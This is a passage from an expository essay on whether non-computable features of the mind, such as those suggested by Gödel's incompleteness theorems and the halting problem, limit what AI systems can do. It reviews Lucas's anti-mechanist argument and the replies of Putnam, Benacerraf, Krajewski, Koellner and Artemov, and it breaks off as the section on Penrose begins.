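# Whether Non-Computable Features of Minds Limit What AI Systems Can Do

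## What it means for something to be non-computable

Computers carry out algorithms, and since the 1930s mathematicians have known of precisely stated tasks that no algorithm can perform. Some philosophers, physicists and engineers believe that understanding a proof, having an original idea or being conscious also involves a process that no algorithm can carry out. They conclude that computers will never match people in these respects, however fast they become. Critics accept the mathematics but deny that this conclusion follows. They point out that nobody has yet shown a human being doing anything a computer could not do in principle.

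The dispute has lasted partly because the claims about minds are not as exact as the mathematics. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, credits Alan Turing's definition of computability and Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems with making the question precise enough to argue about. Even then, he considers only the mathematical outputs of an idealised human mind, leaving aside creativity, moral judgement and falling in love. Many people who use the argument against AI have those abilities in mind when they reject mechanism, the thesis that some Turing machine could produce everything a human mind can do or prove. It is also an open question whether a computer could simulate every physical process, including those in the brain.

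### Algorithms, Turing machines and the Church–Turing thesis

An algorithm, such as long multiplication, is a finite list of exact instructions that someone can follow step by step without judgement. Logicians also use the term "effective method", for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions. The instructions must be exact and finite in number. They must produce the result in a finite number of steps if carried out without error. A person must in principle be able to follow them with only paper and pencil. Following them must require no insight, intuition or ingenuity.

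The last condition is informal, and in 1936 Turing proposed an exact definition to replace the whole idea. A Turing machine has an endless tape divided into squares, a scanner that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a fixed table determines what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. The machine can run for any length of time. Turing also described a universal machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine given a description of that machine on its tape. Modern computers are finite, physical versions of the universal machine.

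A function is computable if some Turing machine gives the right output for every input; otherwise it is non-computable. One can prove by counting that Turing machines cannot compute everything. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so one can number all the programs. Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that no such numbering can cover all the real numbers. So some real numbers have digits that no program can print one after another, although programs can do this for π and *e*.

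The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by an algorithm. It is named partly after the American logician Alonzo Church, who made an equivalent proposal in the same year as Turing using a quite different approach. Part of the evidence for the thesis is that several different definitions turned out to pick out the same functions. Gödel, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, thought it remarkable to have a definition "not depending on the formalism chosen".

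Turing supported the thesis by analyzing how a clerk calculates. The clerk can tell apart only finitely many symbols, can take in only so many squares at a glance, and has only finitely many states of mind that matter to the calculation. Each step depends on the clerk's present state of mind and the symbols in view. If that description is right, a Turing machine can do the clerk's job. Gödel admired the analysis but later objected to the finite limit on states of mind. He thought that the mind keeps developing as it works, so the number of its distinguishable states might have no finite limit.

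In 1936 a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living, and the Church–Turing thesis concerns what such a person can calculate by following rules, not what physics permits. People on both sides of the argument about AI have confused the two. The philosopher John Searle, for instance, once inferred from the thesis that a digital computer can trivially simulate the operations of the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the thesis rejects that inference. It is a separate and open question whether a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen accuracy. The entry calls the claim that it can the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis, after two physicists who proposed versions of it in 1985.

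Logic alone cannot settle whether a process could compute more than a Turing machine can. If a machine took one second over its first step, half a second over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on, it would complete infinitely many steps in two seconds. It could then give the values of functions that no Turing machine can compute. Any such process is called hypercomputation. No one has built such a machine, but if anything prevents it, the obstacle is physical.

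### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run for ever. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually halts on that input. Running the program and waiting does not solve it, because a program that has not stopped after a year may still stop tomorrow. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, set out the usual proof that no program can do the job:

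1. Suppose that a program H does it. Given any program p and any input, H outputs "yes" if p halts on that input and "no" if it does not.
2. Use H to build another program, Q. Given the text of a program p, Q first runs H to find out whether p halts when its input is its own text.
3. If H outputs "yes", Q goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "no", Q stops at once.
4. Now run Q on its own text. If Q halts, then H must have output "no", which means that Q does not halt. If Q does not halt, then H must have output "yes", which means that Q does halt.
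5. Both cases are contradictory. Building Q from H was routine, so the fault lies in the supposition that H exists.

Writers commonly credit this proof to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu find neither the problem nor the word "halt" there, though the paper proves closely related results. Stephen Kleene published the argument in 1952, and Martin Davis gave the problem its name in 1958. The computer scientist Christopher Strachey recalled in *An impossible program*, a 1965 letter to a journal, that Turing had given him a proof verbally in 1953, so Turing evidently knew of the problem by then.

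The proof shows that no single program can correctly determine whether every program halts. For many individual programs, the question is easy to answer. In principle, brute force can even answer it for every program that has only *n* bits of memory. Such a program has at most 2ⁿ possible states, so if it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. All real computers have finite memory, but the theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory.

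A program can list all the programs that halt by running the first for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three, and so on, printing the name of each one that stops. No program can list all the programs that run forever, because the two lists together would solve the halting problem. In *Martin Davis*, a survey of Davis's work, De Mol, Matiyasevich and colleagues (2025) call the discovery of sets that are listable but not decidable a major one in the theory of computability.

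Non-computable problems also occur in ordinary mathematics. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a general method of telling whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has an integer solution. For example, x² + y² = 2 has the solution x = 1, y = 1, while x² + y² = 3 has none. Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and Yuri Matiyasevich together showed that no algorithm can do this for all such equations, with Matiyasevich completing the proof in 1970.

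Human mathematicians have no general method for these equations either. They work on them case by case, as a program might. To argue that minds can do more than machines, one therefore needs a reason to think that people can solve some whole class of non-computable problems, not just evidence that such problems exist. A computer can also prove that the limit exists. *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem* (Boyer and Moore, 1982) describes a program that proved the theorem above, with Boyer and Moore suggesting definitions and intermediate steps.

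### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

The best-known arguments against mechanism start from theorems about proof, which Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and inference rules whose proofs an algorithm can check. It is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, sound if it proves only true statements, and complete if it proves either the statement or its negation for every statement in its language. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives them, the two theorems come to this:

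- First theorem: if a formal system F is consistent and contains a certain amount of elementary arithmetic, then F is incomplete. Some statement in the language of F is such that F proves neither it nor its negation.
- Second theorem: if a formal system F is consistent and contains a certain amount of elementary arithmetic, then F cannot prove that F is consistent.

The theorems require only a small amount of arithmetic. Seven axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication are enough for the first theorem, and the standard proofs of the second need a little more. Gödel assumed something slightly stronger than consistency in the first theorem, but J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936 by using a different sentence.

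Gödel's proof yields a particular unprovable statement, the Gödel sentence G(F). He gave every formula and every proof a code number, so that "this is a proof of that in F" became a relation between numbers, which arithmetic can express. He constructed G(F) so that F proves it is equivalent to the statement that no number is the code of a proof of G(F) in F. Loosely, G(F) means that G(F) has no proof in F.

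Suppose F proved G(F). Some number would then encode that proof, and F could prove this by calculation. By the equivalence, F would then also prove the negation of G(F), which would make F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it has no proof of G(F), and G(F) is therefore true, because it holds exactly when F has no proof of it.

The reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G(F) holds, and F can prove this conditional too. To assert G(F) outright, one must also know that F is consistent, which F cannot prove. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have both argued from Gödel's theorems that minds are not machines. Much of the controversy is about whether people can know that a system matching their own powers is consistent.

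A larger system can prove G(F), if only by taking it as an axiom, but that system then has a Gödel sentence of its own. Some branches of mathematics are complete, including the arithmetic of addition without multiplication and Euclidean geometry in its standard logical form, and an algorithm can settle every question in either of these.

Theorems about proof also apply to computers because formal systems correspond to programs. For example, a formal system might have one axiom, "0 is even", and one rule, which infers "n + 2 is even" from "n is even". Its theorems are "0 is even", "2 is even", "4 is even" and so on. A corresponding program prints 0, then repeatedly adds 2 and prints the result. Its starting value corresponds to the axiom and its loop to the rule, so it prints exactly the numbers that the system proves to be even.

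The translation works for any formal system, however rich. A program can generate every possible string of symbols, shortest first, check whether each is a valid proof, and print the last line of those that are. Hilbert had required a "mechanical procedure" for checking proofs, and the lecture *A Century of Controversy over the Foundations of Mathematics* presents Turing's machine as what that phrase had meant all along. Conversely, for any program that lists statements, there is a formal system whose theorems are those statements and their logical consequences. Koellner describes the match between what formal systems prove and what Turing machines produce as a basic theorem of the subject.

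With this correspondence, a version of the first theorem follows from the halting problem. Let F be a sound system that can express statements of the form "program p halts on input x", with enough arithmetic to prove every such statement that is true. If F always proved either the statement or its negation, a program could solve the halting problem by listing the theorems of F until one or the other appeared. No program can solve the halting problem, so some program runs for ever on some input although F cannot prove that it does.

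### Intractable, unpredictable, random and unexplained

People writing about minds often call a problem non-computable when they mean that it is intractable. An intractable problem can be solved by an algorithm, but the algorithm would need more time or memory than could ever be available. For example, a truth table can be filled in by rote to check whether a formula of elementary logic is true for every combination of true and false component statements. With 300 component statements, the table has 2³⁰⁰ rows, about 10⁹⁰, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No one could ever write out that table, but the problem is still computable because the method would give the answer with enough time and memory.

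Unpredictability is also distinct from non-computability. For example, one rule repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 3/10, the rule gives 21/25, then 336/625, and a program can compute every later term exactly. But if the starting value is a measurement with an error in the tenth decimal place, the error roughly doubles at each step, and the forecast is worthless after about thirty-five steps. Mathematicians call such systems chaotic. An observer cannot predict them for long without knowing the starting point exactly. A computer that follows the same rule from a slightly different starting point will take a different path but behave just as erratically.

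An endless series of fair coin tosses is almost certain to be non-computable, because so few sequences are computable. Philosophers dispute whether physical randomness, if it exists, would refute the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis. Yet coin tosses do not help anyone compute a chosen non-computable function. If a coin-tossing program could solve the halting problem with better than even odds of being right on each input, an ordinary program could solve it too, by working through the possible series of tosses and taking the majority answer. The proof above shows that no ordinary program can do this. Randomness in a mind would therefore not by itself enable it to compute functions that Turing machines cannot.

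Lastly, a question can be open without being non-computable. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Hamkins and Nenu describe a program that searches for them and prints another digit whenever it finds a new pair. Nobody knows whether it will keep printing forever. But only an infinite family of questions can be non-computable, and this is a single yes-or-no question, so either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" already answers it correctly. How brains give rise to understanding is also an open question, and our current ignorance of the process is not evidence that it is non-computable.

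### The general form of the argument

The arguments against AI that draw on these ideas share a pattern:

1. Human minds have some feature X.
2. X is non-computable.
3. AI systems only compute.
4. Therefore AI systems lack X.

Lucas and Penrose take X to be the ability to see that certain mathematical statements are true. Other writers take it to be creativity, feeling, or the way living things are organised. Most of the dispute is about the second premise, but the conclusion is also ambiguous, because "lack X" can mean that AI systems cannot behave as people do, that they cannot understand what they are doing, or that they cannot be conscious. The first is a claim about capability, meaning what a system can reliably do, judged by its outputs. Even if a machine produced every theorem a mathematician could, that would not settle whether it understood what it was doing or was conscious.

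Strictly, only functions and problems are computable or non-computable. Behaviour fits that definition reasonably well, since we can treat it as a function from circumstances to responses, but consciousness, in the sense of subjective experience, does not. "Consciousness is non-computable" might mean that conscious beings do things that no program could reproduce. It might instead mean that running a program would not produce experience even if every output were right, and an argument for this second claim does not support the first.

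Penrose drew a similar distinction in his book *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), where he separated four positions:

- A: all thinking is computation, and carrying out the right computation is enough to produce conscious awareness.
- B: awareness comes from the physical action of the brain. A computer could simulate that action, but the simulation would not by itself produce awareness.
- C: awareness comes from the physical action of the brain, and a computer could not even simulate that action properly.
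- D: no scientific account, physical or computational, can explain awareness.

Penrose defends C, and looks for the non-computable action in objective reduction, his proposal that gravity makes quantum states collapse. The philosopher David Chalmers reviewed the book, and Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, objected that the list runs separate issues together. He put three questions in its place. What does it take to simulate our physical action? What does it take to evoke conscious awareness? And what does it take to explain it? To each, one may answer that computation is enough, that it takes physics beyond computation, or that not even physics is enough. That makes 27 combinations, and Penrose's positions each settle only part of the matter:

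| Penrose's position | To simulate our physical action | To evoke awareness | To explain awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Computation is enough | Computation is enough | Left open |
| B | Computation is enough | Physics beyond computation | Left open |
| C | Physics beyond computation | Physics beyond computation | Left open |
| D | Left open | Left open | Not even physics is enough |

D answers a different question from the others, so it is compatible with each of them. Chalmers combines it with A. He thinks the right computation would give rise to consciousness, but that neither computation nor physics alone would explain why. Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who produces sensible Chinese by following rules without understanding a word, belongs under the second question. Of Penrose's four positions, only C implies that a computer cannot do everything a person does.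 Someone who holds B can accept that a machine might one day do all of it, and deny only that the machine would experience anything.

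## Gödel's theorem and Lucas's argument against mechanism

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing defended the idea of thinking machines and answered the objections he expected, including one he called the mathematical objection. For any given computer, one can use Gödel's theorem or Turing's own results to construct a question that the computer will answer wrongly or never answer. The objection's proponents conclude that machines have a disability that the human intellect does not share.

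Turing replied that mathematicians had proved that each particular machine has limits, but people had only asserted, without proof, that the human intellect has none. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that anyone who finds a question one machine gets wrong has scored a "petty triumph" over that machine alone, since a different machine might answer it correctly.

The idea is older than Turing's article. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, finds it in a 1941 paper by Emil Post, another founder of computability theory. Post wrote that once someone had built a machine for doing logic, people could prove a theorem that the machine does not prove. On reflection, he decided this showed only that people cannot build a machine that does all the thinking they can, and did not rule out that people are machines.

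### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel reached a similarly guarded conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He distinguished true mathematical statements from those that humans could prove if they had unlimited time and made no mistakes. Koellner, who reconstructs the lecture in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, calls the humanly provable statements "absolutely provable" and assumes, as Gödel did, that they are all true.

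Suppose that some Turing machine lists exactly the humanly provable statements. The formal system corresponding to that machine is then sound, so by the first incompleteness theorem there is a true statement that it neither proves nor refutes. But the system proves everything that people can prove, so no human being could ever settle that statement either. Gödel concluded that at least one of these must hold:

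- The human mind surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics.
- Some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable, meaning that no proof a human mind could conceive would settle them.

Some of the unsolvable problems would be about whether a particular polynomial equation has an integer solution. Gödel noted that both halves of the disjunction might be true.

Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine, but he did not think he could prove it. Suppose that a mathematician examines a list of axioms and rules and sees with certainty that they are correct. She then also knows that they are consistent, which the axioms themselves cannot prove, so they do not contain all the mathematics she knows. A machine therefore cannot match her if she can be certain that everything it produces is true, but it might match her if she cannot be certain of this. Gödel allowed that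 the human mind might be equivalent to such a machine. In that case, he said, we would mistake our inability to understand our own workings for a sign that our minds are inexhaustible. He hoped for a proof that the mind is not a machine once logicians had resolved the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth.

Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact". William Reinhardt later proved a precise version of it in a system that Koellner calls EAT, which has axioms for arithmetic, truth and absolute provability. Avron (2020), in *The Problematic Nature of Gödel’s Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose’s Theses*, denies that mathematics alone can establish any such claim about people. The proof requires "everything humanly provable" to be a definite collection, and Avron sees no reason to think it is one. Mathematicians have disagreed about which methods of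 proof are valid. For most of the history of mathematics, nearly all of them rejected proofs that treat an infinite collection as a completed whole, but most now accept such proofs.

Gödel also thought that if the mind surpasses every machine, it cannot be reduced to the brain, because the brain appears to be a finite machine made of neurons. Avron objects that this argument assumes a Turing machine can compute whatever any physical machine can. That assumption goes beyond the Church–Turing thesis.

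### Lucas's argument

Lucas claimed to prove the half of the disjunction that Gödel had left unproved. Looking back on the argument, Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, recalled that he wrote it in the wake of Turing's article. Turing's own theorem is easier to prove and applies directly to machines, but he thought that Gödel's gave him something more. The argument in Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, runs as follows:

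1. A machine has a definite number of built-in assumptions and types of operation, so the statements of arithmetic that it produces as true are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. Minds can do simple arithmetic and are consistent, so a machine that matched a mind would have to do arithmetic and be consistent as well.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F does not prove its Gödel sentence G(F), so the machine cannot produce G(F) as true.
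4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G(F) is true.
5. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, and the machine is not an adequate model of the mind.
6. The same reasoning applies to any machine that anyone specifies, so mechanism is false.

Lucas argues that adding a randomising device to the machine makes no difference as long as the device only chooses between steps that the rules permit. If it could choose forbidden steps, the machine would start "proving" falsehoods.

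Lucas compared the argument to a game in which the mechanist moves first. If the mechanist offers a machine that proves the theorems of Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, Lucas replies with PA's Gödel sentence, G(PA). The mechanist can add G(PA) as a new axiom, but that makes a different machine with its own Gödel sentence, which Lucas gives in reply. The mechanist can then build in an operation that adds every Gödel sentence in the series at once. The improved machine still has a finite specification, so it too has a Gödel sentence. Lucas expects to find such a sentence for any machine the mechanist offers.

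In reply to Turing, Lucas agreed that each triumph over a machine is petty and that some other machine could reverse it. But he took mechanism to mean that one particular machine can do everything a mind can do, so a single failure, however trivial, rules a machine out. He expected machines to outdo people in many respects and did not claim that minds are better than machines. He thought engineers could build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, but that no machine could simulate all of it at once.

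Turing had also suggested that a sufficiently complex machine might start having ideas of its own, much as a pile of fissile material behaves differently above its critical size. Lucas accepted that this might happen, but said that if such a device could answer the Gödel question about itself, it would no longer count as a machine, and its makers would have created a mind. Krajewski observes that the dispute then becomes partly about words. It is not only about words, because a program on an ordinary digital computer corresponds to a formal system, however complex the program is, and so would remain a machine by Lucas's definition.

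Avron says that almost every logician who has written about Lucas's argument or Penrose's later arguments has rejected them. These logicians do not all object to the same premise.

### Knowing that a machine is consistent

Critics usually attack premise 4. Hilary Putnam objected that F itself can prove that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true, so Lucas has no advantage over the machine unless he also knows that F is consistent.

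Koellner gives an example of a system that nobody knows to be consistent. It consists of PA with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture connected with the prime numbers, added as an axiom. Logicians can restate the hypothesis as the claim that a certain calculation never turns up a counterexample. If the hypothesis is false, a counterexample exists and PA can verify it, so the enlarged system is inconsistent. If the hypothesis is true, all the axioms are true and the system is consistent. Knowing whether this system is consistent would therefore settle one of the hardest problems in mathematics. Lucas might say that an idealised mathematician could solve it eventually. But doing the same for every possible system would require a power that no algorithm has, so this reply assumes what Lucas was trying to prove.

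Lucas replied that the mechanist must vouch for the machine's consistency, since it is the mechanist who offers the machine as a model of the mind. If there is any doubt, Lucas asks the mechanist whether the machine would prove its own Gödel sentence. If it would, it is inconsistent and so is no model of a mind. If it would not, it must be consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything, and its Gödel sentence is then true.

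Krajewski answers that the mechanist may not know whether the machine is consistent either. No program can even list all the consistent machines and no others. If one could, a second program could start from the axioms of PA and add the Gödel sentence of every machine on the list. All of these sentences would be true, so the second program would be consistent and would itself be on the list. Its own Gödel sentence would then be one of its axioms, which would contradict Gödel's theorem. So if only consistent machines are allowed in the game, someone must be able to pick them out in a way that no machine can. A computer could construct a Gödel sentence from a machine's program and draw the right conclusion from the mechanist's yes or no, so neither step takes special insight.

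Krajewski also has a more general theorem against Lucas. It states that an opponent of mechanism who replies to every machine by a fixed, mechanical method is inconsistent. The theorem assumes that, given a consistent machine, the method returns a statement that the machine does not produce. The statement need not be true, and the method may do anything when given an inconsistent machine.

If all the replies together were consistent, a program could list them along with their logical consequences, and that program would be a consistent machine. The method would then have to reply to the program with a statement the program does not produce. But the program produces every reply, so the replies cannot all be consistent. When the replies are Gödel sentences, the inconsistency comes from the replies to inconsistent systems. An inconsistent system proves its own Gödel sentence, which is therefore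 false, and someone who cannot tell which systems are inconsistent will end up asserting some of these false sentences.

Lucas later said that his style of argument was not precise enough to turn into a program, although an intelligent mind could understand and apply it. That would exempt him from the theorem, but he would then need a reason other than Gödel's theorem to think that no program could do what he is doing.

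Lucas had other grounds for claiming to know that people are consistent. Gödel's second theorem concerns proofs within a formal system, and mathematicians can argue for a system's consistency from outside it, as Gerhard Gentzen did for Peano arithmetic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Lucas acknowledged that the reasoning in such a proof must also be consistent, and that this can be questioned in turn. It is also unclear how people could reason about their own minds from outside, as they can about Peano arithmetic. As a last resort, Lucas argued that we must assume our own consistency to think at all, but that assumption could still be false.

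David Lewis raised a different problem with the game. It does not have to end after infinitely many rounds, because the system that contains all the sentences added so far has its own Gödel sentence, and the players can continue from there. Lewis agreed that no machine could produce every statement reachable by continuing this way without limit, but he denied that Lucas had given any reason to think a human could. The further the process goes, the harder it becomes to specify which system the players have reached. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter similarly argued that no algorithm covers all the stages and that any person would eventually be unable to continue.

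### A machine that cannot identify itself

Writing down a machine's Gödel sentence requires knowing the machine's program. Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that if the human mind has a program, that program may be too complicated for anyone to write out or understand. People would then be machines with a Gödel sentence that they could never find. Gödel had already allowed for this possibility in his lecture.

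Lucas replied that finding the sentence might be difficult, but that other mathematicians and computers could help him. In *Satan Stultified*, Lucas (1968) also complained that Benacerraf had saved mechanism by leaving it unknown what kind of machine we are, which "evacuates Mechanism of all content". He granted in the same paper that his argument could not be purely mathematical and needed philosophical premises about machines and minds.

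The charge of emptiness is unfair, because a claim that something exists can be true and can matter even if nobody can identify the thing. Mechanism might also be open to ordinary evidence. In an email to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Shapiro (2006), in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, noted that Gödel's theorem prevents a person only from proving with mathematical certainty that they are a particular Turing machine, but they could still have very good inductive evidence that they are. Gödel made the same concession in 1972, when he told the logician Hao Wang that a machine equivalent to mathematical intuition might exist and that people might even discover it empirically, although they could not prove that it was equivalent.

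Koellner turns this into a set of exact results, using the system EAT. Its axioms describe an idealised mind with extraordinary powers. This mind can prove every truth of elementary logic, including those with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. It can draw any conclusion that follows from what it has proved. It never proves a falsehood, and whenever it can prove something, it can also prove that it can. Koellner grants all this for the sake of argument, because the more powerful the mind is, the easier it should be to show that no machine matches it. Three versions of mechanism then fare differently:

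| Claim about the idealised mind | Result in EAT |
|---|---|
| Some Turing machine produces exactly the statements the mind can prove. | Compatible with the axioms (Reinhardt) |
| The mind can prove that some Turing machine does this. | Compatible with the axioms (Timothy Carlson) |
| There is a particular Turing machine of which the mind can prove this. | Contradicts the axioms (Reinhardt) |

Mechanists need only the claim in the first row. Since it is compatible with the axioms of EAT, no argument from those axioms can refute it. The axioms also allow the idealised mind to know that it is a Turing machine without knowing which one, just as people can know that a lottery has a winner without knowing who it is. Koellner suspects that opponents of mechanism have mistaken an argument against the claim in the third row for one against the claim in the first.

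He concludes that the early arguments of Lucas and Penrose fail and that opponents of mechanism need either stronger assumptions or a new framework. He cautions that EAT only seems to include everything Lucas and Penrose assume, since they never state all their assumptions. His conclusion does not cover Penrose's later argument, which needs a less restricted notion of truth.

### Inconsistent minds and idealised minds

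Premise 2 is that minds are consistent. Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might instead be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own Gödel sentence, so Lucas could not cite that sentence as something the machine is unable to prove.

Lucas admitted that people contradict themselves but regarded this as a malfunction. When people notice a contradiction, they withdraw one side of it, whereas an inconsistent machine would affirm both sides and every other statement too. He considered a machine that would prevent this by discarding the longer proof whenever it found proofs of both a statement and its negation. Lucas rejected this machine as irrational, because it would accept a form of inference on one occasion and refuse it on another only to avoid a contradiction. That may be a fair criticism of the machine's reasoning, but one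 would also need to show that people do not reason in a similar way, and people do not always apply forms of inference consistently.

There are other ways to be inconsistent without asserting everything. In paraconsistent logics, a contradiction does not imply every other statement. A contradiction can also go unnoticed. Krajewski recalls that Gottlob Frege's system of logic turned out to be inconsistent, and that most of mathematics went on as before when paradoxes appeared in set theory over a hundred years ago. He finds it very implausible that people are hopelessly inconsistent, but he does not think anyone can rule it out.

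Mathematicians also change their minds. The logician Hartley Rogers proposed a machine that adopts unproved statements as provisional axioms and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas answered that if the machine adopts and drops axioms by definite rules, Gödel's method still applies to it. Putnam disagreed and said in 1995 that Gödel's theorem does not apply to programs that can withdraw statements they have accepted. Putnam seems to be right on this point. The theorem concerns systems whose theorems a program can list. If a program sometimes withdraws statements, there may be no way to list only those it will never withdraw.

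Some critics of Lucas say that people may be consistent machines without knowing it, and others say that people may be inconsistent machines. A supporter of Lucas could complain that these critics contradict each other. Krajewski replies that people are either consistent or not, and Lucas's argument fails in both cases.

C. H. Whiteley took up Turing's point that people have limits too. His reply to Lucas, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), calls the argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". The example associated with him is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas asserted it and remained consistent, he would have done what it says he cannot do, so it would be false. Lucas could work this out, and he would then have to deny what he had just asserted, which would make him inconsistent. So he cannot consistently assert the sentence. That is what the sentence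 says, so it is true, and everyone else can say so without contradiction.

Lucas's colleagues can therefore assert a truth that Lucas cannot. If one such failure shows that a machine is not equivalent to a mind, Lucas's failure seems to show that his mind is not equivalent to his colleagues' minds. The parallel is not exact, because G(F) is a precise statement about numbers, while "consistently assert" is an informal phrase, and self-referential sentences in everyday language often lead to paradox. Still, Whiteley's example makes Lucas's inference look weak, since being unable to assert one sentence about oneself need not reveal any lack of intelligence.

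Finally, no real person could play Lucas's game for long, because people die and most could not follow the proof of Gödel's theorem. The philosopher David Boyer observed in 1983 that each person produces only a finite output in a lifetime, which a machine could be programmed to reproduce exactly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lucas thought this missed the point, because he was asking what a living person could still do rather than what a dead person had done.

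That is a reasonable reply to Boyer, but it makes the argument depend on an idealised mind, and on how far that mind is idealised. If the ideal mathematician merely has more time and paper and makes no slips, a Turing machine might still match everything she does. If she can also tell whether any system is consistent, no machine can match her, but only because her definition includes a non-computable power. Gödel's theorem does not show in either case that human beings have such a power.

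### Whether a system can verify its own consistency

Lucas and his critics usually assume that a consistent machine cannot establish its own consistency. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, disputes this and says that recent results dismantle the argument of Lucas and Penrose. He accepts Gödel's theorems as mathematics but questions whether the formula that Peano arithmetic cannot prove expresses what people mean by consistency.

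The formula Con(PA) means that no number *x* codes a proof of 0 = 1. It is meant to be about the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but the axioms of PA are also true of structures that contain extra, "non-standard" elements larger than all the ordinary numbers. In some of these structures, a non-standard element satisfies the formula for coding a proof of 0 = 1, although it does not correspond to any finite proof. PA cannot prove Con(PA) because it cannot rule out such elements. Hilbert, who first called for proofs of consistency, asked only that no finite proof end in a contradiction. Artemov argues that this requirement is weaker than Con(PA) and that PA can prove it is met.

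Artemov expresses Hilbert's requirement as an infinite series of statements: 0 is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1, 1 is not the code of such a proof, and so on. A selector proof of such a series has two parts. The selector is a program that takes any number *n* and constructs a proof of the *n*th statement in Peano arithmetic (PA). The verifier is a single finite proof in PA that the selector always succeeds. Artemov says that mathematicians often reason this way without naming the method. For example, to show that the product of two polynomials is always a polynomial, they explain how to calculate the product's coefficients for any pair and then prove that the result is correct.

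When the selector for consistency receives the code of a proof in PA, it does the following:

1. It finds an upper limit on the logical complexity of the formulas in the proof.
2. It constructs a definition of truth for formulas up to that limit. PA cannot define truth for all its formulas at once, but it can do so for each level of complexity.
3. It shows, line by line, that the axioms in the proof are true according to this definition and that each inference leads from truths to truths.
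4. Since 0 = 1 is not true according to the definition, the proof does not end with it.

PA can prove that this procedure always works. But more complex proofs require stronger axioms, so no finite selection of PA's axioms is enough for all of them. The logician E. Gadsby showed that if a finite selection were enough, PA could prove Con(PA) after all. Artemov concludes that Gödel's second theorem rules out only selector proofs that use a fixed finite part of PA.

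One familiar objection is that an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency, so a system's proof of its own consistency is no evidence that it is consistent. Artemov replies that the evidence for consistency is the informal mathematical argument in the four steps above. Formalising it in PA only confirms that it uses no assumptions from outside PA. Another objection is that selector proofs tacitly use a rule that infers "every number has this property" from separate proofs for 0, 1, 2 and so on. That rule would make PA stronger and allow it to prove Con(PA). A selector proof does not make this inference and adds no new theorems to PA.

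Artemov describes a selector that shows why the informal argument matters. Given a number, this selector checks whether it is the code of a proof of 0 = 1. If it is not, the selector proves this by calculation. If it is, the selector uses the contradiction to "prove" that it is not, since anything follows from a contradiction. PA can verify that this selector always succeeds, but it would succeed even if PA were inconsistent. Artemov excludes it because no genuine argument for consistency lies behind it. He points out that the traditional approach needs similar judgements, because PA can prove some contrived consistency formulas, which logicians do not count either. But a supporter of Lucas could ask who makes these judgements, since formal verification alone does not distinguish the good selector from the bad one.

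The results also leave premise 3 unchanged. Selector proofs add no theorems, so a machine that produces only the theorems of PA still cannot produce G(PA). The results do challenge Lucas's further claim that a machine, unlike a self-conscious mind, could never conclude that it was consistent.

The supposed human advantage reappears with a stronger system. The logicians Kurahashi and Sinclaire noticed in 2019 that PA cannot give a selector proof of the consistency of PA together with Con(PA), or of any system that extends it. Yet anyone who is sure that the axioms of PA are true is also sure that Con(PA) is true, and hence that the two together are consistent. Such a person therefore claims to know something that PA cannot establish even by Artemov's method. If the mechanist adds Con(PA) to the machine, Lucas can repeat the argument. But to claim any advantage, he must still know that his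 starting axioms are true, and when the machine is supposed to model his whole mind, Putnam and Benacerraf doubted that he knows this.

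## Penrose's two arguments that mathematical understanding is not computable

Penrose learned the details of Gödel's theorem in 1952–53, when he sat in on a logic course as a graduate student in algebraic geometry at Cambridge. Penrose (1996) recalls that his earlier view was probably close to "strong AI", which treats thinking as computation. He had also worried that some mathematical truths might be inaccessible to human reason. The course reassured him, because he took Gödel to have shown how people can go beyond any system of rules they have reason to trust. He concluded that human understanding must be more than computation.

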